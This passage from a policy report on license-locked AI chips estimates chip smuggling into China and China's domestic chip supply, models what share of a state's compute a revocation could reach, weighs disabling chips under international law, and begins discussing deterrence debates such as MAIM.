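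Epoch's researchers estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, they listed cases of chips disappearing from legitimate supply chains and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000 H100e. Second, they estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips in China and how many chips each sold, which gave about 700,000 H100e. The methods are not fully independent, since some cases appear in both, but their rough agreement is reassuring.

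The known cases total about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In the first, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips through a front company. In the second, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

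Trade records provide separate evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also identifies shipments through Southeast Asia and purchases by universities as likely routes.

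NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). In his written statement, Huang maintained that NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. The statement did not estimate how many chips had gone missing, so his testimony supports the claim that China has smuggled NVIDIA chips but does not narrow Epoch's range.

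Senators also worried about chips that never enter China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Grunewald estimated in November that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's medians imply slightly more than half.

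Today a smuggled chip adds to the AI capability China would keep, but a chip with a license lock would need its license renewed even if it was smuggled. Smugglers could request renewals by pretending that the chip was in an approved data center. Once the licensing authority discovered the deception, it could refuse the next renewal without having to find the chip.

### Chips made in China

Domestic chips are the most predictably growing part of China's supply. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 supplied by Huawei since the start of 2024, and another 200,000 or so by Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller companies.

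Domestic chips now make up more than half of China's AI chip market, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that their share will reach 90%. If that forecast is right, at most a tenth of the chips China buys could come with a foreign revocation mechanism.

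Huawei still depends on foreign parts. Its best chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and Chinese factories do not yet make enough of it. Epoch expects about 430,000 of this year's chips to be Ascend 910Cs using memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and another 80,000 to be newer Ascend 950s using smuggled memory. At about 0.77 H100e for a 910C and 0.5 for a 950, those chips provide

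$$430{,}000 \times 0.77 + 80{,}000 \times 0.5 \approx 370{,}000$$

Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up its memory stockpile this year. A government that wants to limit China's retained capability might therefore achieve more by stopping memory shipments than by locking processors, although stopping shipments would not affect the chips China already has.

### How much of China's computing power a lock could reach

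To see what a lock might achieve in China, suppose that the country has $U$ H100e of unlocked chips when locked ones go on sale. It then adds $m$ H100e of locked imports and $d$ of domestic chips each year. After $T$ years, the share that an authority could revoke is

$$\frac{mT}{U + (m + d)T}$$

if no chips wear out. For $U$, take the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside the country, and for $d$ take 900,000 a year, about what Huawei is making now. Legal imports of 460,000 H100e over roughly five years work out to about 90,000 a year. The table shows the result after three years for that figure and two higher ones.

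| Locked chips arriving each year | H100e a year | Revocable share after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports at their past average | 90,000 | 6% |
| Those imports plus 300,000 smuggled | 390,000 | 21% |
| A large reopening of trade | 500,000 | 25% |

The figure of 300,000 is close to ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025. If smuggling continued at that rate with locked chips, most of the chips an authority could revoke would be ones it never meant China to have.

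These shares are probably too high, because manufacturers are unlikely to have a hardened lock ready before mid-2028 and China will keep adding unlocked chips until then. Retiring old chips or importing more powerful ones would raise the share, but China would have to import far more than it has in the past for the hypothetical state's 62.5% loss to become realistic.

### A state that makes no chips

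A Gulf state that imports nearly all its AI chips would be much more exposed. Suppose it has 100 units of revocable chips, 5 units of older, unlocked chips and no domestic production. After a refusal, it would keep 5 of its 105 units, or 4.8%, compared with 37.5% for the state that makes some of its own chips.

A state that lost its imported chips could try to buy replacements from China. But 100,000 H100e would be more than a tenth of Huawei's output this year, and China's own developers are short of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations expects that shortage to get worse. Replacing a large data center this way could take years, even if Beijing were willing to sell.

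The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also depend on American companies for more than chips. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes multibillion-dollar partnerships intended to put American cloud services, semiconductors and AI models at the center of both countries' plans. The US government could therefore withdraw cloud accounts and model access at the same time as licenses. The partnerships are also meant to keep out Chinese technology, so if they succeed, both countries will have few alternatives already installed.

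A lock would thus most affect the states that have tied themselves most closely to the United States. They might not accept that exposure, partly because buyers distrust revocable chips. A Gulf government that saw a dispute coming could buy some Chinese chips first, even slower ones. If the importer in the example added 20 units of them, it would keep 25 of 125 units, or 20%.

### Efficiency gains and the gap with rivals

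Better software lets a state do more with the chips it has left. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the computing power needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a state that drops from $C_0$ units to $C_1$ can match its old performance on that score after

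$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln(C_0 / C_1)}{\ln g}$$

months. For the invented state, with $C_0 = 160$, $C_1 = 60$ and $g = 13$, that comes to about 4.6 months.

This is the fastest case, because part of the fall in cost comes from newer chips, which the state could no longer import. If better models and software alone reduced the cost by a factor of 3.6 a year, recovery would take a little over nine months. The state would also need access to those improvements. It could download published models and read research papers, but foreign companies might keep their best methods secret.

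A state that matches an old score can still fall behind its rivals, which can use the same improvements and also keep buying chips. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. For example, a rival that starts with 1,600 units and triples its stock in a year would add 3,200 units, while the state might add 40 units of domestic chips.

| | State | Rival | State as a share of rival |
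|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 160 | 1,600 | 10% |
| Just after | 60 | 1,600 | 3.75% |
| One year later | 100 | 4,800 | 2.1% |

If the state had kept its revocable chips and imported 100 more units, it would have had 300 units after the year, or 6.25% of the rival's total. Its position would still have worsened, but by much less.

The same formula gives the loss as time behind a rival. If the rival triples its stock every year, $g$ is 3, and falling from 160 units to 60 puts the state another 10.7 months behind in computing power. So the state might regain its old benchmark score within five months and still be almost a year further behind its rival in computing power.

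Growth may slow. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Even at that rate, the state in the example would have to increase its own output very quickly to stop the gap from widening.

Huawei's output shows how hard it is to replace imported chips with domestic ones. The Council on Foreign Relations made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production, with output rising from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would still fall relative to NVIDIA's, from 5% to 2%, because NVIDIA would make more chips and each would be much faster. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the estimated capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center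 in the world.

Chinese AI models are closer to the frontier than China's share of the world's AI computing power, about a seventh, might suggest. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months. A state that loses some share of its chips may therefore lose a smaller share of its AI capability. But some of China's closeness to the frontier may come from distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, among the pressures on Chinese developers. If the crackdown works, capability will depend more on the number of chips.

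### Running old models and training new ones

If licenses for its imported chips are withheld, a state still has its models' weights on ordinary storage drives and can load them onto any suitable chips it has left. A model with a trillion weights, at eight bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them could just hold the weights. With 16 chips for each copy, to leave room for users' data, 10,000 chips could run 625 copies, each serving many people at once.

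Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Suppose that the invented state was using 80 of its revocable units for a three-month training run, or 240 unit-months of work, and lost them just after the start. It could begin again on other chips:

- On all 60 remaining units, the run would take four months, but the state would have nothing left for anything else.
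- On the 40 domestic units, it would take six months, plus the time needed to adapt the software.
- On the 20 older imports, it would take a year.

The first option is also the least realistic, because chips from different makers run different software and do not easily work together on one job. New frontier training would therefore be disrupted first and for the longest time.

China's experience suggests that moving training to domestic chips is difficult. Epoch AI looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western chips. These models predate Huawei's recent growth, but in July 2026, when domestic chips already had more than half the market, Li still described NVIDIA as dominant in frontier training.

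DeepSeek's V4 is a partial exception. The company released a preview in April 2026 and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's chips. Reuters later reported that Huawei chips had been used for some of the training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* notes that "training" covers several stages. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of words or word fragments, takes more computing power than fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or producing artificial training data. Huawei did not specify which stages its chips were used for.

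According to a leaked transcript of a talk to investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 4,000 of NVIDIA's recent B-series. That would be around 10,000 H100e, a tenth of what a leading American developer might use for training. A state with that many chips could keep improving its existing models, even if it had to put off pre-training a larger one.

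The state would also decide who got the remaining chips. If its armed forces had been using 10 of the 160 units, it could still give them 10 after the refusal and leave 50 for everyone else, who previously had 150. Companies and universities would lose two-thirds of their computing power, while the military would lose none. To limit military use, an authority would have to reduce the total below what the military needed, which here means disabling more than 150 of the 160 units. The lack of new models would eventually affect the armed forces, but they could continue the operations they ran on existing ones.

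The state would lose even less capability if many of its chips had been idle before the loss. The demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, assumes that only about 20% of China's installed chips are running at any given moment, with a plausible range of 10% to 30%. At 20%, the invented state would be using an average of 32 of its 160 units. The 60 units it kept could do the same work by running 53% of the time.

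That calculation is optimistic. Some chips are probably idle because they are in the wrong place, lack suitable software or are needed for busy hours, and losing other chips would not fix those problems. But an authority that counted only installed chips would overestimate the immediate damage if many of them had been idle.

### Chip failures and lost software support

The 37.5% would shrink as older imports broke down. If 5% of them failed each year and the state could not replace them, its 20 unlocked units would fall to about 15.5 after five years. With the same 40 domestic units, it would still have 34.7% of its original computing power, or 32.4% if the failure rate were 10%. Breakdowns would therefore matter much less to this state than the original refusal, provided it could maintain its domestic chips. The Gulf importer would lose nearly all of its remaining computing power to breakdowns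 over time.

ChinaTalk's count includes chips that have already burned out, so the number of working imports is somewhat lower. The oldest legal imports, NVIDIA's A100s and A800s, make up only about 100,000 of the 460,000 H100e. Most of the others are from 2023 or later and should have several years of use left. Smuggled chips are a bigger worry because NVIDIA would not service a large cluster of them, and ChinaTalk found it unclear how well other engineers could fix the problems.

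Losing software support or firmware updates would hurt the unlocked NVIDIA chips only slowly. Domestic chips would keep their manufacturer's support, but Huawei's software is much less mature than NVIDIA's, and Epoch thinks Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than their ratings imply.

If each domestic unit did only 70% as much useful work as an imported one, the example's 40 domestic units would be worth 28 imported ones. The state would then start with the equivalent of 148 imported units and keep 48, or 32.4%. Moving work from NVIDIA's chips to Huawei's would also take engineers away from improving models, which a count of chips leaves out.

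The state's remaining capability could rise over time as well as fall. A state that had to use domestic chips would find more of the faults in their software and have a stronger reason to fix them. If the useful output of each of the 40 domestic units rose from 70% to 90% of an imported unit's, the state would gain the equivalent of eight imported units without making any new chips.

### Data that would show the size of the loss

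The widest ranges in ChinaTalk's count are for rented and smuggled chips, so better records of those chips would improve the total most. American cloud providers know how much computing power they sell to companies headquartered in China. ChinaTalk asked the four largest providers what share of their computing power goes to these companies, and none would say. A know-your-customer rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would require providers to identify their foreign customers.

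The most useful number for estimating smuggling would be the share of cases that investigators detect. Epoch considered rates from 10% to 80%. If the roughly 282,000 H100e in known cases were all genuine, an 80% detection rate would imply a total of about 350,000, and a 10% rate would imply 2.8 million. Epoch's evidence from dealers makes 2.8 million unlikely, but a wide range of totals remains possible.

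Serial numbers could narrow the range. Suppose that investigators have one list of $n_1$ chips that left legitimate supply chains and another of $n_2$ chips that dealers offered for sale in China, and that $k$ chips are on both. If the lists are independent, the total is about

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{k}$$

With 60,000 chips on the first list, 20,000 on the second and 3,000 on both, the estimated total would be 400,000. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method would underestimate the total if the same large smuggling rings tended to appear on both lists, so investigators should also repeat the estimate without the largest cases.

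China's government has given its own figure for the country's AI computing power, but has not made clear which kind of operation it counts. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech that put the total at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) That would equal about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit ones. A breakdown by chip model would remove the ambiguity, and records of how many hours each type of chip ran would show how much spare capacity there was. In Corvino's calculation, changing the share of chips in operation by one percentage point changes the national estimate by about 186,000 H100e.

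Independent engineers could test how well domestic chips replace imported ones by training the same model on Huawei and NVIDIA clusters with the same rated performance and comparing how long each took. They should count the time spent adapting the software and recovering from crashes, because a state forced to switch would face those delays too.

None of this would show how much AI capability a state loses when it loses a given amount of computing power. An AI developer could test that directly by giving two similar teams the same data and starting model, but letting one team use only 37.5% as many chips, and comparing their new models after six months and after a year. The team with fewer chips should also have to use older ones and get no help from their manufacturer. If its model were only slightly worse after a year, an authority could expect little from revoking chips in a state with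 a domestic supply like the one in the example. If the gap kept growing, revocation would be more useful than the six-month results suggested.

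## Whether disabling a state's chips is coercion or aggression in international law

Withholding a chip's license is almost certainly not aggression in international law, which reserves that term for armed force, although a state that lost a third of its computing power this way might well call it that. The refusal could still be unlawful if it broke a treaty or coerced the state, and some other ways of disabling chips come closer to force. No chip that needs such a license is publicly on sale, so there is no public state practice or court ruling on refusing to renew one. Lawyers have to reason from general rules and from cases on other subjects.

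### From unfriendly acts to aggression

Many hostile acts between states are legal. Unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation is called retorsion, and the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, gives embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. The table lists the graver categories and how the target may respond to each.

| Category | Legal test | What the target may do |
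|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly act | The act breaks no obligation | Unfriendly acts of its own |
| Prohibited intervention | The act coerces a state on a matter it may decide freely | Countermeasures without force |
| Use of force | The act is armed force, or has comparable scale and effects | Countermeasures without force; a complaint to the Security Council |
| Armed attack | The force is among the gravest, judged by scale and effects | Necessary and proportionate force in self-defense |
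| Aggression | A state uses armed force in breach of the UN Charter, with grave enough consequences | Self-defense, if the act is also an armed attack |

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." The Charter does not define force, but Article 41 lists breaking off economic relations and communications among the measures "not involving the use of armed force" that the Security Council may order. In 1945, the states drafting the Charter also rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend Article 2(4) to economic measures. Together, these are good evidence that cutting off trade is not force, even if it does a lot of damage.

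The International Court of Justice (1986) ruled that a state may respond with force only to an armed attack, not to lesser uses of force. Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting the contras, an armed opposition group. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense, so an American authority would have weak grounds to object if a target state took the same view.

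The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression*, adopted in 1974 as Resolution 3314, gives examples such as invasion, bombardment and the blockade of ports, none of which resembles switching off a chip. The list is not exhaustive, and the Security Council may decide that other acts qualify, but a later commentary, the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression*, notes that the Council has rarely if ever used the definition. Any permanent member, including the United States and China, can veto such a finding even in its own case, because the Charter's duty to abstain does not extend to decisions about aggression.

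### When economic pressure becomes coercion

A state intervenes unlawfully when it coerces another state on a matter that the other may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The Nicaragua case is the best guide to how this rule applies to trade. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and, on May 1, 1985, declared a general trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that these measures together amounted to unlawful intervention. The International Court of Justice disagreed, holding that a state may stop trading with another whenever it likes, unless it has committed itself to continue.

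The United States had made such a commitment in a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce with Nicaragua. Ending the treaty required a year's notice, which the United States gave only on the day it declared the embargo. The International Court of Justice found, by twelve votes to three, that the embargo breached the treaty. The treaty made an exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, but the Court did not let the United States alone decide what was necessary, and it found no evidence that the embargo was. An authority could therefore lawfully refuse licenses to one country but breach a trade treaty if it refused them to another.

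The comparison with chips is inexact, because refusing a license affects chips already sold. The Court ruled only on the economic measures Nicaragua had complained about, so a state could argue that disabling equipment in its data centers goes further than declining to trade. The judgment still supports the authority's position, because it shows that severe economic pressure is not automatically coercion.

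A state could more easily show that it is free to decide how it uses AI. The Court held that no rule limits a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. By the same reasoning, a state may build as much AI as it likes, including military AI, until it agrees to a limit. If it had joined a treaty capping the size of training runs, it could no longer claim to be free to exceed the cap.

Governments define coercion differently. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Prohibition of intervention*, from an online reference hosted by a NATO-affiliated center in Estonia, collects their official positions. Australia defines coercive means as those that deprive a state of control over inherently sovereign matters. Disabling a state's chips only to shrink its military AI, without demanding anything in return for restoring them, might meet that test. Austria defines coercion as an attempt to compel a state to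 change its behavior, which is easier to show if the authority disabling the chips makes a demand. The African Union's definition includes economic means, threats and unsuccessful attempts.

The closest example, from Canada's position, is a state using a cyber operation to disrupt a major gas pipeline, which compels another state to change its position in energy negotiations. An authority that disabled a data center to win a trade dispute would be doing much the same thing. The authority's reasons therefore matter. Offering to restore licenses in exchange for lower tariffs looks far more coercive than withholding them because the buyer passed the chips to a banned weapons program.

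China's 2021 position, which does not mention coercion, is that no state may intervene in other states' "rights to survival, security and development in cyberspace." *The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention* (Seppänen and Smith, 2025) finds that China sets a lower threshold for unlawful intervention than liberal democracies do. For example, China's embassy in London claimed that a British visa scheme for Hong Kong residents seriously contravened international law. Beijing would very likely say the same about a license refusal, but that would be weak evidence that the refusal was illegal.

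In a 2016 joint declaration, Russia and China condemned interference aimed at changing legitimate governments and objected to unilateral sanctions that have no basis in international law. Neither objection shows whether they would treat disabling a state's chips as a use of force. EU Cyber Direct, a European cyber diplomacy project, describes China as reluctant to specify how the law of self-defense applies to cyber operations.

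### Equipment that stops working without breaking

Lawyers disagree about whether making a chip useless without physically damaging it counts as harm. The best-known attempt to answer this is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, in which a group of experts set out 154 rules for cyber operations in 2017. It is an academic text and is not legally binding (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The manual treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber use of force. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Collective responses to cyber operations* uses the same test, which leaves most economic and political coercion outside the ban on force.

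Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, gave the American view that cyber activities causing "death, injury, or significant destruction" would probably count as a use of force. His examples included triggering a nuclear meltdown and opening a dam. Disabling the chips in a data center does not closely resemble these examples.

France and the Netherlands go further and accept that an operation without physical effects could be a use of force. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force*, the relevant factors include the operation's intrusiveness, its purpose, the kind of target it hit and whether the military was behind it. On those criteria, a military agency that shut down another army's computers would be much closer to using force than a civilian regulator that declined to sign a file.

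An operation may also violate a state's sovereignty without being forceful or coercive. The Tallinn experts agreed that disabling equipment in another state could sometimes be enough, but disagreed on how serious the loss of function must be. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Cyber operations against medical facilities* finds that the threshold for remote operations is unsettled. The United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break.

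### Declining to renew a disclosed license

A refusal to renew can be unlawful even if the authority describes it as a mere omission, in which it sends nothing and the chips stop by themselves. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state can commit a wrong by omission as well as by action. These articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts rely on them heavily. Whether the refusal is a breach depends on whether the authority owed the state a renewal, as it would if a trade treaty promised one. Without such an obligation, the state had no legal right to keep receiving renewals.

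The state might reply that the authority built the lock, so the refusal is only the last step of a longer act. Under the Commission's articles, several actions or omissions can together make up one wrong. But some rule has to make the series wrongful, and Nicaragua failed when it argued that a series of economic measures added up to intervention.

Calling the refusal an omission helps the authority least against a charge of coercion, because withholding something a state depends on can put as much pressure on it as an action can. It helps more against a charge of violating sovereignty, which is hard to establish when nothing crosses the border, and against a charge of using armed force, which has little in common with not signing a file.

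Disclosure also helps the authority, because a state's valid consent makes an act lawful toward that state, within the limits of the consent. However, the buyer is usually a company, and its signature on a sales contract does not bind its government. An import approval from a ministry that had read the license terms would be much better evidence of the state's consent. The terms would also limit that consent. For example, a government that accepts losing licenses for diverting chips to weapons work has not agreed to lose them in a dispute over fishing rights.

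The authority can reverse its refusal by issuing the next license, and customers know in advance when their chips will stop working. The refusal is most likely just an unfriendly act if it stays within terms the importing government accepted and breaks no treaty.

### Sending a hidden off command

An authority that hides an off switch in the chips gives up its best defense, the state's consent, because a government cannot consent to a function it does not know about. Using the switch means sending a signal into the state's territory, and states that treat sovereignty as a separate rule could call this a violation if enough equipment stopped working. If the purpose was to force a change of policy, most published positions would support calling the shutdown prohibited intervention.

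Whether disabling the chips is also a use of force depends mainly on what the command does to them. If a second command can restart them, the shutdown would probably not meet Koh's test. If the command instead burns eFuses, the one-time links inside a chip, the chips will never run again. Disabling 100,000 chips this way would destroy $3 billion of equipment at an illustrative price of $30,000 each, even if the building were untouched. The target state could plausibly call that significant destruction.

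An authority could also permanently disable chips with Petrie's embedded lock by deliberately erasing every copy of the key that signs their licenses, which it could hardly describe as declining to renew them.

### Disabling chips that an army has seized

Suppose an army invades a neighboring country and seizes its data centers, much as Russian troops took farm machines in Melitopol. The invasion is itself the first example of aggression on the General Assembly's list. The invaded government keeps its sovereignty over the territory and can ask the authority to disable the chips. The authority then has the legally relevant government's consent, so the occupier has little basis to complain of intervention.

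If the invaded government approves the switch's use, it hardly matters here whether the switch was secret from the invader. That government will probably prefer a reversible method, because it hopes to get the chips back. The authority should still consider civilians under occupation, who may depend on the same data centers.

The law is different if a government seizes a foreign company's data center in its own territory. States may expropriate foreign property for a public purpose if they pay compensation, so the seizure could be legal. The company's government could still refuse licenses it had never promised. To justify a hidden off command, it would probably have to show the seizure was unlawful.

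### Chips that run hospitals or power grids

Disabling the chips that control a power grid could cut power to a hospital and kill patients, even if every chip stays intact. Koh's test covers deaths that an operation directly causes. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Cyber operation against the power grid* notes that some of the Tallinn experts would go further and treat severe harm to critical infrastructure as an armed attack, even without destruction. An off command with such foreseeable effects could therefore be a use of force, and possibly grounds for self-defense.

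Consent at sale offers much less protection here, because a government that accepts a license lock has not agreed to let people die. The authority can restart the chips, but that does not reverse a death. Disclosure still matters, because an operator who knows the expiry date can move vital work elsewhere. Under the Commission's articles, an operator's negligent failure to do so can reduce the compensation that the authority owes for an unlawful refusal.

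An authority cannot see what runs inside a sealed data center, and an uncooperative state could falsely claim that all its chips serve hospitals. To limit the harm, the authority could offer emergency licenses for a small number of chips, say 500 out of 100,000, which could keep essential services running without restoring the capacity to train a leading model. An authority that made this offer and gave a month's warning would have a far stronger case than one that disabled all the chips overnight.

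### Countermeasures and necessity

An authority may sometimes break an obligation lawfully in response to another state's wrong. Suppose that five governments agree to cap their training runs and to keep renewing one another's licenses, and that one of them exceeds the cap. Another member that wanted to withhold renewals as a countermeasure would have to proceed as follows:

1. It establishes that the state has broken an obligation owed to it. If it is mistaken, it may be committing a wrong itself.
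2. It calls on the state to comply.
3. It gives notice that it has decided to withhold renewals and offers to negotiate. It may skip this step if it must act urgently to preserve its rights.
4. It keeps the measure commensurate with the injury.
5. It chooses a reversible measure where possible and resumes renewals once the state complies.

Withholding licenses fits well with the requirement that countermeasures be reversible. Giving notice is more of a problem, because the state could use the time to stockpile licenses. The exception for urgent cases might allow an immediate limit on extra licenses during negotiations. Countermeasures must also be proportionate. If the state used 20,000 chips beyond what the treaty allowed, stopping 20,000 would be easier to defend than stopping all 100,000, but the numbers need not match, because the seriousness of the breach also counts. Countermeasures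 can never include force or override fundamental human rights, so they could not justify blacking out a hospital.

Countermeasures are also meant to be taken by the injured state. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that the United States could not take countermeasures for wrongs allegedly done to El Salvador. In 2001, the International Law Commission described the practice of other states taking countermeasures as "embryonic", and the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) reported that those preparing the next Tallinn Manual were still discussing collective countermeasures.

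An AI treaty might avoid this difficulty. Under the Commission's articles, every party counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others. Breaching a cap on training runs could qualify, because each government would accept the cap only if its rivals did too.

An authority that feared a training run would cause a catastrophe could also plead necessity, even if the state had broken no promise. It would have to show that disabling the chips was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril," and that doing so did not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. A forecast that a model might be dangerous would be unlikely to meet this standard. The plea is also unavailable to a state that contributed to the danger, and the target would surely argue that exporting the chips was such a contribution.

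### What changes during an armed conflict

Between states at war, the law of armed conflict becomes the main constraint. The parties may attack only military objectives, and they must take precautions to spare civilians. They must also refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. A cluster used to plan an army's strikes would be a lawful target, but one used to run a bank normally would not.

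These rules protect civilians from "attacks," so the dispute about loss of function returns in another form. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), published at West Point, sets out competing definitions that all have some support among states:

- The Tallinn Manual's basic rule requires injury or physical damage.
- A broader view includes a loss of function so serious that someone must replace physical components.
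- Another includes disabling a system even if nothing needs replacing.
- The broadest also includes corrupting or destroying data.

Burning a chip's fuses would be an attack under all but perhaps the narrowest definition, because the owner would have to replace the chip. A reversible off command would be an attack only under definitions that include disabling alone. Under the narrower definitions, a state at war could switch off a bank's chips without weighing the harm to civilians, as the rules on attacks require. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, examines loss of function without physical damage as a separate scenario because states interpret the law differently. A refusal to renew a license would be even harder to call an attack, since the law defines attacks as acts of violence. Hospitals have special protection whether or not the act counts as an attack.

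### When a company's refusal counts as its government's

If a regulator withholds a license, its government is responsible, and it is no defense that the regulator followed domestic law. A manufacturer's refusal is attributable to the government in some circumstances but not others:

- If the law empowers the manufacturer to decide on licenses for the government, its decisions count as the government's, even when it exceeds its powers.
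- If officials instruct or direct the manufacturer to refuse, the refusal counts as the government's.
- If the manufacturer refuses on its own initiative, perhaps over an unpaid bill, the refusal is only its own, unless the government later acknowledges and adopts it.

Petrie's proposal, in which a regulator decides and the manufacturer only distributes the files, would therefore make the government responsible. A law that forbids manufacturers to renew a state's licenses would do the same, because passing a law is a government act.

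Close ties between a company and its government do not by themselves make the state responsible for what the company does. The International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but did not hold it responsible for everything they did. A chipmaker's government contracts would be even weaker evidence of state responsibility. The written order Anthropic received before it suspended two models in June 2026 is good evidence that the government directed the suspension. Anonymous reports that the White House was behind SpaceX's limits on Ukrainian drones would need corroboration.

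### What would settle the question

A treaty could settle most of these points for its parties, because specific rules agreed between states generally take priority over the Commission's general ones. It would need to specify which reasons justify refusing a license, what notice is required, which uses must keep running and who decides disputes. The parties could also agree that a refusal within those terms is neither intervention nor force.

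A signed acknowledgment from the importing government at the time of sale would be quicker. It would show that the government, and not only a local company, knew about the lock and accepted the conditions. If the government refused, the exporter would learn of the disagreement before shipping the chips.

Official statements would help with states that sign no agreement, and governments are publishing more of them. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* describes positions that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea released before a UN working group's last session in 2025. But general statements leave many questions open. A United Nations compendium of national views concluded in 2021 that states needed further common understandings, and a speaker at a later United Nations meeting regretted that the working group's final report had dropped explicit language on the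 law of armed conflict. The Tallinn Manual 3.0, planned for 2027, will again be an academic work, not law.

Washington and Beijing could each say whether they would regard another state's refusal to renew a disclosed license for chips on their own territory as unlawful intervention. They could also say whether they would regard a command that permanently destroyed those chips as force. Both countries import and export advanced equipment, so each would have to accept the same answers for the equipment it sells. If they declined to answer, the General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which would carry legal weight but bind neither country.

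## Whether the power to disable chips deters conflict or provokes it

A state's response to a license refusal will depend mainly on how much it stands to lose and how badly it can hurt the licensing authority in return, more than on whether it considers the refusal legal or an act of aggression. Supporters of revocation hope that the threat alone would deter a state from dangerous AI work, but critics fear that a state expecting a cut-off would act first, while its chips still worked.

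### A milder option than sabotage or missile strikes

Governments already have more violent ways to stop a rival's AI project than disabling its chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will use them to prevent any one state from dominating the others with artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The possible attacks range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds the assassination of AI researchers and a nuclear explosion high above a country to burn out its electronics. Some people would include such attacks in an international agreement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*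 notes that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

Refusing a license is mild by comparison. It kills nobody directly and leaves the chips intact, and the authority can reverse it by issuing the next license.

The power to disable chips might also avoid some of the problems that critics see in MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that rivals have no obvious threshold for attacking, may not know who attacked them, and cannot be sure that an attack will succeed. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

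| Problem with threatening sabotage | What a license lock would change |
|---|---|
| No clear line for a rival to cross | The authority can publish the conditions for renewal |
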